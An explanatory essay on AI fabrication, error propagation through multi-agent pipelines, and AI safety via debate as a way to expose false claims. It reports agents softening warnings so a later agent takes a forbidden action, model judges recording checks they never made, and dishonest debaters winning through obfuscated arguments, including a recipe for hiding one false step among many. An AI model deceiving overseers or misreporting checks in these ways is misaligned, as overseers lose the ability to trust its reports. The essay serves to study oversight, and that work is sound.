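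Text is now so easy to generate that, past a certain point, more detail in a proposal should make an editor more suspicious. Goldiee's proposal stood out because she had apparently done so many interviews already. Hune-Brown later saw this as a warning sign, since a freelancer who does that much work before anyone has agreed to pay is taking a large risk. Her *Dwell* article quoted ten leading designers and architects, although the magazine's rates start at 50 cents a word. An honest writer could hardly afford to do so many interviews at that rate, but inventing another quotation takes no extra work.

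Some checks still work because they require something other than text. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that the *Mississippi Free Press* suspected an invented columnist only when an invoice arrived in a different name. *Wired* caught "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelancer, in the same way, and at least six publications removed articles under that name. In both cases, editors had missed the fabrication and accepted the work before the request for payment exposed it.

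Much of the harm from fake pitches falls on honest new writers. After weeks of investigating Goldiee, Hune-Brown returned to the other pitches in his inbox. He thought some probably came from promising young writers, but he couldn't face searching for them among the fakes. An editor at The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, describes the flood of fakes as especially troubling for editors whose job includes giving new and underrepresented writers a chance. Editors who respond by hiring only people with impressive bylines will shut those writers out. They will also make bylines more valuable, including those obtained with fabricated articles.

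## How false claims change as AI agents pass them on

An editor who had checked an early draft of Rosenbaum's book would have missed the quotations that AI altered later. Pipelines of AI agents have this problem at every step, because each agent rewrites what it receives. A name may come through unchanged, as the planted false name usually did in Zeng's experiments. But agents calculate with numbers, draw conclusions and then summarise those conclusions, so the person who reads the final report may see only the consequences of an error.

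### From a wrong figure to an approved report

In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, the wrong cost of $71.2 billion becomes harder to check each time one of the four agents rewrites it. The researcher agent takes its figures from company filings, so anyone can check the cost against one line in a filing. To check the analyst agent's 8.3 percent rise, a reader needs the costs for two years and has to redo the calculation. The rise implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before, so the correct cost of $63.1 billion would be a fall of about 4 percent. A reader who doubts the writer agent's claim of supply-chain disruption might investigate Boeing's suppliers, even though the rise came from a wrong number. The reviewer agent has no source documents, so it can check only whether the report is internally consistent, which it is.

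To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar used FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real company filings with known answers. They kept the 140 questions whose answers contained numbers they could alter. After the researcher agent finished, a program changed two or three figures in its output for each question, 346 in all, shifting dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other agents then worked as usual.

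Two detectors checked the text after each agent handled it. One was GPT-4o, acting as a suspicious auditor without access to the filings. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with an answer key, which included the researcher's figures from before the changes.

| Text examined | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the number-matching program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
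| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's approved report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Detection fell most when figures became calculations, and the reviewer made little difference. In the approved reports, 82 of the 346 errors were missed by both detectors.

Singh and Pawar's results suggest that these transformations make errors harder to notice from the prose alone, but leave most of them easy to find for anyone who has the source. This is weaker than their conclusion that the transformations destroy, almost irreversibly, the information needed to check a claim. The program that had the right numbers found two thirds of the errors in the approved reports, slightly more than in the narratives. In the Boeing example, the writer's sentence about supply chains still includes the $71.2 billion figure, so a reader with the filing could look it up.

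Some of the missing errors were probably no longer in the text, because the writer is limited to 300 to 500 words and leaves figures out. When Singh and Pawar reran the pipeline on a different model without any checks, only 65.9 percent of the planted errors were still in the text after the writer finished. A detector can't find a figure that the report no longer contains, but a conclusion based on that figure may remain.

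Without the filings, GPT-4o could judge only whether a number looked plausible. Singh and Pawar tested four other models in the same role on the researcher's figures, where errors are easiest to see. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, caught 51.4 percent and the strongest, Qwen3.5, caught 87.0 percent. All four caught altered percentages more often than any other kind of number, because a profit margin ten points off looks odd, while a large company's costs could easily be 15 percent higher. The wide spread between models suggests that better ones will catch more, although Singh and Pawar call the limit a structural ceiling. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which played all four agents, are both old models by now, so the 50.9 percent is weak evidence of how a current model would do. But even a much better model can't tell which of two plausible costs is right unless it has the filing or has memorized the figure.

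### Where a check does the most good

In the second run, Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A number-matching program with access to the right answers again performed the checks.

| Version | Planted errors left in the final report | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One check after the reviewer | 58.4% | 20.0% |
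| A check at every handover | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar infer that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their experiment also varied whether anyone acted on what the check found. At the handovers, the program marked wrong figures and passed corrections to the next agent. The final check could only raise an alarm. No agent came after it, so the report didn't change, and the 2.3-point difference from the unchecked version is probably chance variation between runs. A final check that could hold the report or send it back might have done much better, since a similar program found 67.1 percent of the errors at that point in the first experiment, but Singh and Pawar didn't test one.

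They also offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive. The check after the researcher missed 24.6 percent of the errors, the one after the analyst missed 48.3 percent and the one after the writer missed 89.3 percent. Multiplying these escape rates gives the predicted survival:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The predicted 10.6 percent is below the measured 16.2 percent, a gap the paper attributes to reformatted numbers that the program failed to match. The larger problem is that multiplying assumes the checks miss errors independently. If they did, all three together would have missed about 37 of the 346 errors, but they missed 80 (23.1 percent). The first check, which came after the researcher, let 85 errors through. The later two caught only about 5 of those, while independent checks would have caught about 48. An error that gets past a number-matching program once will usually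 get past it again, so running it three times was barely better than running it once. According to *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking handovers between agents, multiplying reliabilities along a chain is useful only as intuition, because later agents reuse what earlier ones produced.

Fewer than 23.1 percent of the errors survived because some also dropped out of the text. Without any checks, 39.3 percent of errors disappeared before the final report. If the 80 missed errors had disappeared at the same rate, about 49 would have remained. That is 14 percent of the total, which is closer to the measured figure than the paper's prediction was.

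The same effect inflates the 89.3 percent escape rate, which Singh and Pawar treat as evidence that a narrative makes errors nearly unrecoverable. By the narrative stage, only about a quarter of the planted errors were still in the text, so the check couldn't have caught more than that. Of the errors still present, the three checks caught roughly 78, 74 and 43 percent. Turning calculations into a narrative did make errors harder to catch, but much less than the escape rates suggest.

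Singh and Pawar advise anyone with a limited budget to check the researcher's output first. This worked in their pipeline, where that check alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors and all three checks together caught 76.9 percent. But they had planted every error in the researcher's output, so a check immediately afterwards was bound to look best. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, planted faults at every step of more than 100 workflows and measured the damage to the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in between did the least because later agents often repaired them. Steps that combined many inputs were also vulnerable. Placing checks at the most vulnerable steps first improved accuracy more than placing the same number evenly or at random.

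Ro and colleagues used small models on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a later agent may spot a mistake by working through the problem. An analyst who sees only a wrong cost can't do this. In a pipeline like the Boeing one, it seems sensible to check figures when they enter, while each is still one line in a filing, and to check the finished report for errors introduced later, provided someone can still change it.

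The handover checks rejected a correct figure in only 1 of 266 interventions, but in 87 of them the next agent left out the wrong figure without adding the right one. The version with handover checks had a quality score, which measures internal consistency, of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the version with one final check. Some of this difference must be noise, because a final check changes nothing in the report, yet the unchecked pipeline scored 4.16. The grader also had no access to the correct figures, so it could score a smooth report about a cost increase that never happened above an accurate report with a gap in it. The reviewing model in the refund case went wrong in the same way.

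### Five "verified" summaries

Most claims are ordinary sentences rather than figures that a program can match. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) examines what happens to such sentences when agents only summarise them. The claims came from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and the available evidence was insufficient to support or refute them. Five agents in a row each received the previous agent's text and were told to write a concise "verified" summary for the next. None received new evidence, so none could verify anything. After every step, a separate model judged whether the text still meant the same as the original claim.

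The agents ran on five small open models. When one model did all five steps, the share of outputs equivalent to the original fell, on average across the five models, from 74.7 percent after the first summary to 62.7 percent after the fifth. When each step used a different model, the share fell from 93.5 to 31.3 percent. By the end of the mixed chain, 28.9 percent of the outputs had added information to the claim and 20.7 percent contradicted it. On average, 59 percent of the pieces of information in the final text had no support in the original claim or its evidence.

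*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had already reported this sort of distortion in chains of models that translated a text back and forth, and adding languages or models often made it worse. But Cao and Dou's figures don't establish that mixing models causes the distortion. Their models always ran in the same order, and more than half of the loss occurred at a single step, where Mistral 7B reduced the equivalent share from 79.3 to 41.6 percent. Mistral might do this anywhere in a chain, or it might have done so because of the text it received from Llama. In the same-model chains, a quarter of the claims had changed after one summary, and four more summaries changed only another 12 percent. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the number of summaries.

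A contradiction isn't necessarily a mistake either. Nobody had established whether the claims were true, so an agent may have contradicted a false one because it recognized the error. Cao and Dou measured changes in meaning, so their results can't show whether later agents believed the claims more firmly. Still, five agents had supposedly verified the mixed chain's final summary, and in more than two thirds of cases it no longer meant the same thing as the original claim.

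### What an attached record preserves

Cao and Dou reran the same chains but gave each agent a structured provenance record containing the claim, how well supported it was, its source, any evidence and the steps it had passed through. Each agent returned the claim and the record in separate fields. In the same-model chains, more than 96 percent of outputs at each step were equivalent to the original. The mixed chain preserved every claim through the first three steps and 95.7 percent through the fifth, compared with 31.3 percent without the record.

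The records themselves survived less reliably. Mistral returned a complete record in only 64.6 percent of its outputs, while the next model, Granite, did so in 99.9 percent. The test compares each agent's record only with what that agent received, so Granite's higher score doesn't show that the original records came through all five steps intact.

Preserving a claim does not make it more likely to be true. Cao and Dou say explicitly that their framework does not verify claims or stop agents from passing them on. An unsupported claim reaches the end of the chain unchanged and still marked as unsupported. The label helps readers who look at it, and the original wording helps anyone who checks the claim later. In the Boeing pipeline, such a record would have carried the $71.2 billion figure and the name of the filing to the final report, but somebody would still have had to check the figure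 against the filing.

It is also unclear why the record worked so well. Copying a claim into its own field is easier than summarising it, so the format may have helped as much as the information about support. Jiao and colleagues examined this in experiments with labels for weak sources. A correct label worked equally well as a structured field or a fixed English sentence. With either format, four older OpenAI models presented none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established and accepted all 384 well-sourced ones. When an agent described the grounds in its own words, the next agent still rejected the weakly sourced claims but accepted only 344 of the well-sourced ones. The labels seem to work because no later agent can reword the judgment.

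The label still has to be correct. GPT-4o mini recognised only 23 of 100 weak cases, and when it received its own labels along with its summary, it still presented 73 of the 100 claims as established. The newest models in the study did far better when they read the sources themselves. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 presented none of the 100 weak claims as established. Jiao and colleagues didn't test either model on answering from a summary, so it is unclear how much a current model needs the label.

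Agents can lose warnings as well as facts. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes handovers that pass on a decision without the uncertainty behind it. An agent may also keep a warning but play it down. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent finds that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handover note describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document.

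Sun and colleagues deliberately stress-tested such warnings, so their figures don't show how often warnings weaken in ordinary use. Repeated compression weakened the warning in 97.2 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for compression that kept a fixed set of fields and zero for passing the warning on directly. The researchers then gave two models 64 handover notes, nearly all of them damaged, and the models chose the forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time. Restoring the full warning, including who could lift it and what to do meanwhile, cut this to zero.

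Telling the models to check for authorisation worked nearly as well, with a rate of 1.6 percent, but 95.3 percent of the notes were still damaged. Anyone who judged the pipeline only by its final action would have thought the warning had been passed on intact. Another agent using the same notes without the extra instruction would have had the same problem as the first models.

These experiments mostly involve one claim or one warning at a time. A real report contains many claims, some of which combine several sources. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), it is an unsolved problem to track individual claims reliably through long runs of paraphrase, summary and memory.

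### When later agents remove errors

Passing text through more agents can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten familiar topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored each response from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning claims without factual support. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

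Factual accuracy fell at the same time, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two results are compatible because an agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less, which also removes whatever was true in the claims it deletes. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that the agents corrected 35.2 percent, weakened 19.4 percent, made 7.3 percent worse and deleted 11.4 percent. The agents also spoiled or needlessly removed 3.8 percent that had been right.

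The score fell partly because of which model came last. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and Llama 3 70B always went last in the three-agent chains, so the lower final score may be due as much to how Llama usually answers as to any correction. When the researchers varied the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 to 0.338 and was lowest when Llama came last. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, still better than the roughly 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it answered first. Revision therefore probably helped, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

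These agents also had advantages the Boeing analyst lacked. Each saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were ones covered in a model's training. An agent that has learned how photosynthesis works can recognise someone else's mistake about it, but it is much less likely to remember one company's costs for one year.

Retrieving documents helped accuracy more than adding agents did. The paper gives two different figures for a system that retrieved documents before answering, 0.798 and 0.815, but both are higher than the three-agent chain's 0.769.

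Whether agents seem to spread errors or correct them can also depend on how researchers count hallucinations. For example, a planning agent might write that the booking record says Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. An automated judge that flags every statement in conflict with the facts will count "Lisbon" as the planner's own hallucination, even though the planner has caught another agent's mistake. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdrew an earlier finding for this reason. The finding was that letting agents read all of one another's output raised their hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658, which he had called contamination.

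He couldn't re-score those runs, so he examined a later version of the experiment. Of 50 outputs by agents that had seen a teammate's wrong destination, 49 attributed it to someone else and none asserted it. These agents had instructions to point out discrepancies, which agents in other systems may not have. AI judges produced the new labels, and no human has checked their work yet. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models how connected agents reach a false consensus, draws the same distinction by counting agents that adopt a falsehood but not those that merely repeat it.

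The distinction may explain an oddity in Singh and Pawar's results. The check that followed the researcher's step flagged 75.4 percent of the planted errors and passed corrections to the analyst, yet 70.2 percent of the errors still appeared in the analyst's text. Some analysts may have ignored the corrections, but others may have written that an earlier figure of $71.2 billion was wrong. A count based on matching numbers would still count that sentence as an error.

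## How debate between AI systems is meant to expose a false claim

The agents in a pipeline work on the same task, and usually none of them gains anything by exposing another's mistake. In a debate, only one side can win, so each has a reason to look for anything false in the other's case. Ideally the judge doesn't have to trust either side, because the two narrow their disagreement to a single step that the judge can check.

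### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate, set up as a zero-sum game. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

In an example from "AI Safety via Debate," the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather in February. A complete case for either place would include every argument and every reply to it, but each debater picks the point most likely to win, so the judge follows only one path through them. If both debaters are strong,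 the outcome of that path is evidence about all the others.

Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The hope is that honest answers win most often in training, so that the trained system gives them without anyone running a debate. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle for any particular setting. They don't reward both debaters for being honest together because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and without one the two could collude on false statements that sound consistent.

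### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Their method for counting prime numbers shows how the narrowing works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he points to it. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to 12 to 15. She claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob points to 14 and 15, and Alice has to say which of them is prime. She says 15. Bob wins because the judge can divide 15 by 3.

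The judge has done four small additions and checked one number. Alice couldn't have avoided being caught by dividing her total differently, because a false total always leaves at least one false half. The judge didn't have to trust Bob either, because if Bob had challenged a correct total, Alice could have answered truthfully at every step and won. For numbers up to a million, twenty halvings are enough.

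Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, H. By itself, H can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one AI system offers it a solution, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. If an opponent may reply, Alice wins the question q when she has a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

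∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

More rounds add more alternations. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take an extremely long time. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an analogy. Real debaters also need to be evenly matched, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both. Human judges may also show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes,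 Bob may be unable to correct it with a valid argument.

In theory, debate takes very little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the debate and the input a judge must read. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every elementary step in a computation. The other, Bob, names one step, and the judge checks it against its two inputs. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, most of them to find out which step Bob has named. The paper's figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input is closer to a minimum, because any question that depends on the whole input needs at least that many. For a computation of a trillion steps, the formula allows 43. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Bob has to know which of the trillion steps is wrong.

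### An invented quotation

Suppose a city councillor asks whether a 300-page report on a closed bridge blames poor maintenance. Alice answers that it does, and quotes a sentence from page 212 that says no inspector visited the bridge in 2019. Bob replies that the page contains no such sentence. The councillor turns to the page, reads that inspectors visited twice that year, and decides for Bob. She has read only one page and hasn't had to trust either debater. If the quotation had been real, she would have seen on the same page that Bob's denial was false.

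This works only because Alice had to name the page. If she could attribute the sentence to the report as a whole, Bob would have no passage to point to, and the councillor would have to read all 300 pages to confirm that the sentence was missing.

Often she wouldn't need to open the report. Irving and colleagues describe a game about a photograph that the judge can't see, in which each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is right. Bob's silence about page 212 would be evidence in the same way, if he has the report, has looked at the page and wants to win.

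Suppose Alice attributes the sentence to a private phone call with an inspector. Bob can say the call never happened, Alice can insist it did, and the councillor must again decide whom to trust. Irving and colleagues compare this to arguing over how a coin landed when nobody reveals the coin. In the refund case, an opponent with access to the server could have won by pointing to the crash log. Once the clean-up had deleted the log, the opponent could only have said that the 500 conversations seemed doubtful. A judge could refuse to count any claim that the debaters can't trace to something checkable. That would rule out the invented phone call, but it would also rule out an honest debater's claim when the source really had spoken in confidence.

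### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater sometimes can't locate the error even when all the evidence is available. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they had people debate physics problems under rules based on the original game. Dishonest debaters first exploited vague wording. A debater might claim there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10", counting 5 both times. The researchers' remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which they save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient.

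In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem for which they found no remedy, which they call obfuscated arguments. Such an argument reaches a false conclusion through so many steps that neither debater can find the few false ones. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that quick tests show is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. Bob knows that one of these statements must be false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might find this argument suspicious, but they consider their physics examples much harder to tell from honest arguments.

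There is also a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. She then defends each in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. If all 20 are true, the judge has learned almost nothing, because a sound argument always passes this check and Alice's passes 98 percent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.02.

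Bob can truthfully say there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, sound argument, so the judge can't rule for Bob on that basis. Bob may also be unable to explain how he knows the conclusion is false. An expert may recognise a wrong answer after seeing thousands of similar problems, without having a chain of reasoning that a layman could check.

Alice knows which sentence is false when she invents a quotation, but when she obfuscates, she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the intermediate values that a model computes. They think this would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. If Alice doesn't know where an error is, reading her activations wouldn't help Bob find it.

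Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when random checking could expose its flaws. The argument must be either short enough for such checking to work or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are false. They believe neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions.

### Restricting the argument

Later protocols avoid obfuscation by limiting which arguments debaters may use. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires debaters to write out their reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time and care. The honest debater can work through the same procedure and point to a step that the other side got wrong. This takes little more work than solving the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays fixed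 however long the procedure is. If a model drafts a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, a person would judge a few sentences instead of reading the whole document.

However, the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole procedure, which becomes impossible when a problem branches too much. If each problem splits into ten subproblems, ten levels of splitting produce ten billion end points. The method also does not cover an expert's hunch that nobody can write out.

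It also uses human judges only in training. In use, it accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. This makes Bob part of a chain of vouching, and his silence supports the answer only to the extent that he is well trained and has access to the evidence.

The same three researchers then studied arguments too large for either debater to work through. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of picking out the false one. He can give each of the 1,024 steps a 99.9 percent chance. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she can't show that any of his estimates is badly wrong. Yet together, the 1,024 small doubts cast serious doubt on a conclusion that needs every step to be true. However, the protocol works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities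 wouldn't change the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of arguments more simply, and its main example makes stability easier to picture. Alice, an AI agent that has carried out a social science study, defends one of its assumptions by claiming that most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she claims this of 66. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 must be incorrect or not support the assumption. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her, so eleven picks would expose her about 96 percent of the time.

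If Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers, one false claim would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him win by showing that her argument is too fragile.

Checking a paper may require another round of debate about its supporting claims, and the chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level. If the chance is one in four at each level, it falls to one in 64 over three levels, and the debate must be repeated 191 times for a 95 percent chance of catching the lie. That is still far fewer than the roughly 970,000 end points of a three-level argument with 99 branches at each level.

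Earlier guarantees for prover-estimator debate held only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on Alice's. Under the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each side on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol limited to asking people for verdicts cannot work with substantially fewer checks. But a fragile argument can be correct. If Alice is honest but her conclusion depends on a thousand steps being true, as it may in a long proof, she has to find a less fragile argument or accept far more repetitions.

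### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Elasky and colleagues describe one that Buhl and others sketched in 2025, in which training by debate makes a system honest. The system's developer would have to show that debate rewards correct answers and that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments. The sketch relies on a protocol with the stability condition to show this, so it covers only questions that have sturdy arguments.

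Two further assumptions concern training. The debaters must explore widely enough to discover good replies and unusual lies. Otherwise, a bad strategy may survive because no opponent learned to answer it. Training must also converge to something close to the best possible play. Irving and colleagues describe how it might go in circles instead. Both debaters become honest, they forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

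The safety case also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they actually receive. Formal work on debate mostly can't test this assumption because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it defines correctness by human judgments. Occasional random errors matter little because they tend to cancel out over many judges and debates, but systematic errors don't cancel out. If most people misread a certain kind of graph in the same way, a debater trained to win will learn to steer disputes towards such graphs. Bob can then point to exactly the right step and still lose because the judge will misread it.

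## What judges do with debaters' claims in experiments

Researchers test whether judges reward correct answers by giving them questions with known answers. A judge reads a debate or a consultancy and gives a verdict, and the researchers count how often the verdict is right. Most of these experiments record nothing else, but a few also record whether the judge checked anything first, which shows whether the judge added evidence or only repeated what a debater had said.

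### Stories the judge couldn't read

In an early experiment, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) had 19 people, most of them from a university debate team, argue about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the full story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote. When debaters quoted the story, the software highlighted genuine quotations, so an invented one would not have been highlighted. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

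When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were no more accurate in debates (78 percent) than in consultancies (80 percent). GPT-4 argued poorly for false answers. In consultancies, judges reached the right answer 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one, but only 74 percent of the time when it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used similar stories and a stronger model, and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

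| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A tool compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without quotations, model judges did worse in both debate and consultancy, because an advocate of the wrong answer could lie more easily. Model judges did best when they saw quotations and no arguments. The tool matches only words, so a genuine sentence taken out of context would still pass.

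Even with the tool, model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. Khan and colleagues don't report how often, and the judges were models from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment also didn't vary the debaters' stated credentials, so it can't show how much a title or a famous name would sway the judges. Model judges did favour longer arguments, even when they were weaker.

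Much of debate's benefit in these experiments came from giving judges text they couldn't otherwise read. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5 percent, so debate recovered about three fifths of the accuracy lost by withholding it. Kenton and others tested debate in 2024 on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything and so didn't need this help. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, add that it offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly.

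These results don't show exactly how much the hidden text matters, and it can't explain everything. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8 percent against 3.5), yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. Who chose the passages mattered more than how much text was revealed. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

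In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In a quarter of them, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could respond to the other.

### Five pairs of models

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a stronger model answers a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model, from which no information is hidden, judges whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defends its own answer, so it doesn't have to argue for one it would reject. Debate adds a critic, which runs on the same stronger model and may agree with the answer.

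Most of the answers were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have looked accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones. If three quarters of the answers are correct, approving every answer gives 75 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 43.

The table shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy. The last two columns give the verification rate, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing a program step by step. Each range covers a short and a long version of the protocol.

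| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Verification without a critic | Verification with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

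Simpler instructions for the judge cut the first pair's gain to 7.3 points, so the gains on the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. The results for the other two pairs are indistinguishable from zero, though a gain of a few points could have gone undetected.

Debate mainly helped judges reject wrong answers. In the Opus pair, 72 of the 119 answers were right and 47 were wrong. After consultancy, the judge approved 69 of the right answers and 33 of the wrong ones. After debate, it approved 71 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones, which is still nearly half of the wrong answers. The likelihood ratio of an approval rose from about 1.4 to 2.1.

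Almost all of the debate's effect came from the critic's first statement. On the three successful pairs, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Adding a second consultant that defended its own answer did not help as a critic did. One judge's score rose by 2.1 points, which may be chance, and another's fell by 5.6.

A better judge also benefited less from the critic. When the researchers replaced the first pair's judge with a model as large as the debaters, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge scored about the same as the old one after a debate, but much better without one.

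### Checking the critic or quoting it

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also verify what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to succeed. The judges in the two failed pairs also checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge's verification rate fell from 67–82 percent to 16–31 percent.

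In one transcript from the first Qwen pair, a program had to build a tree whose branches added up to a requested total, or report that no such tree existed. The critic objected that the program accepted totals that were too small. The judge worked through a three-node tree that neither side had used, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program. The same judge had approved the program without the critic.

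In a transcript from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The program printed 4 instead of 1. In its table of checks, the judge wrote that the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1, but no such rule existed. The judge approved the program with 99 percent confidence, and readers of its verdict would have seen a record of a check that never took place.

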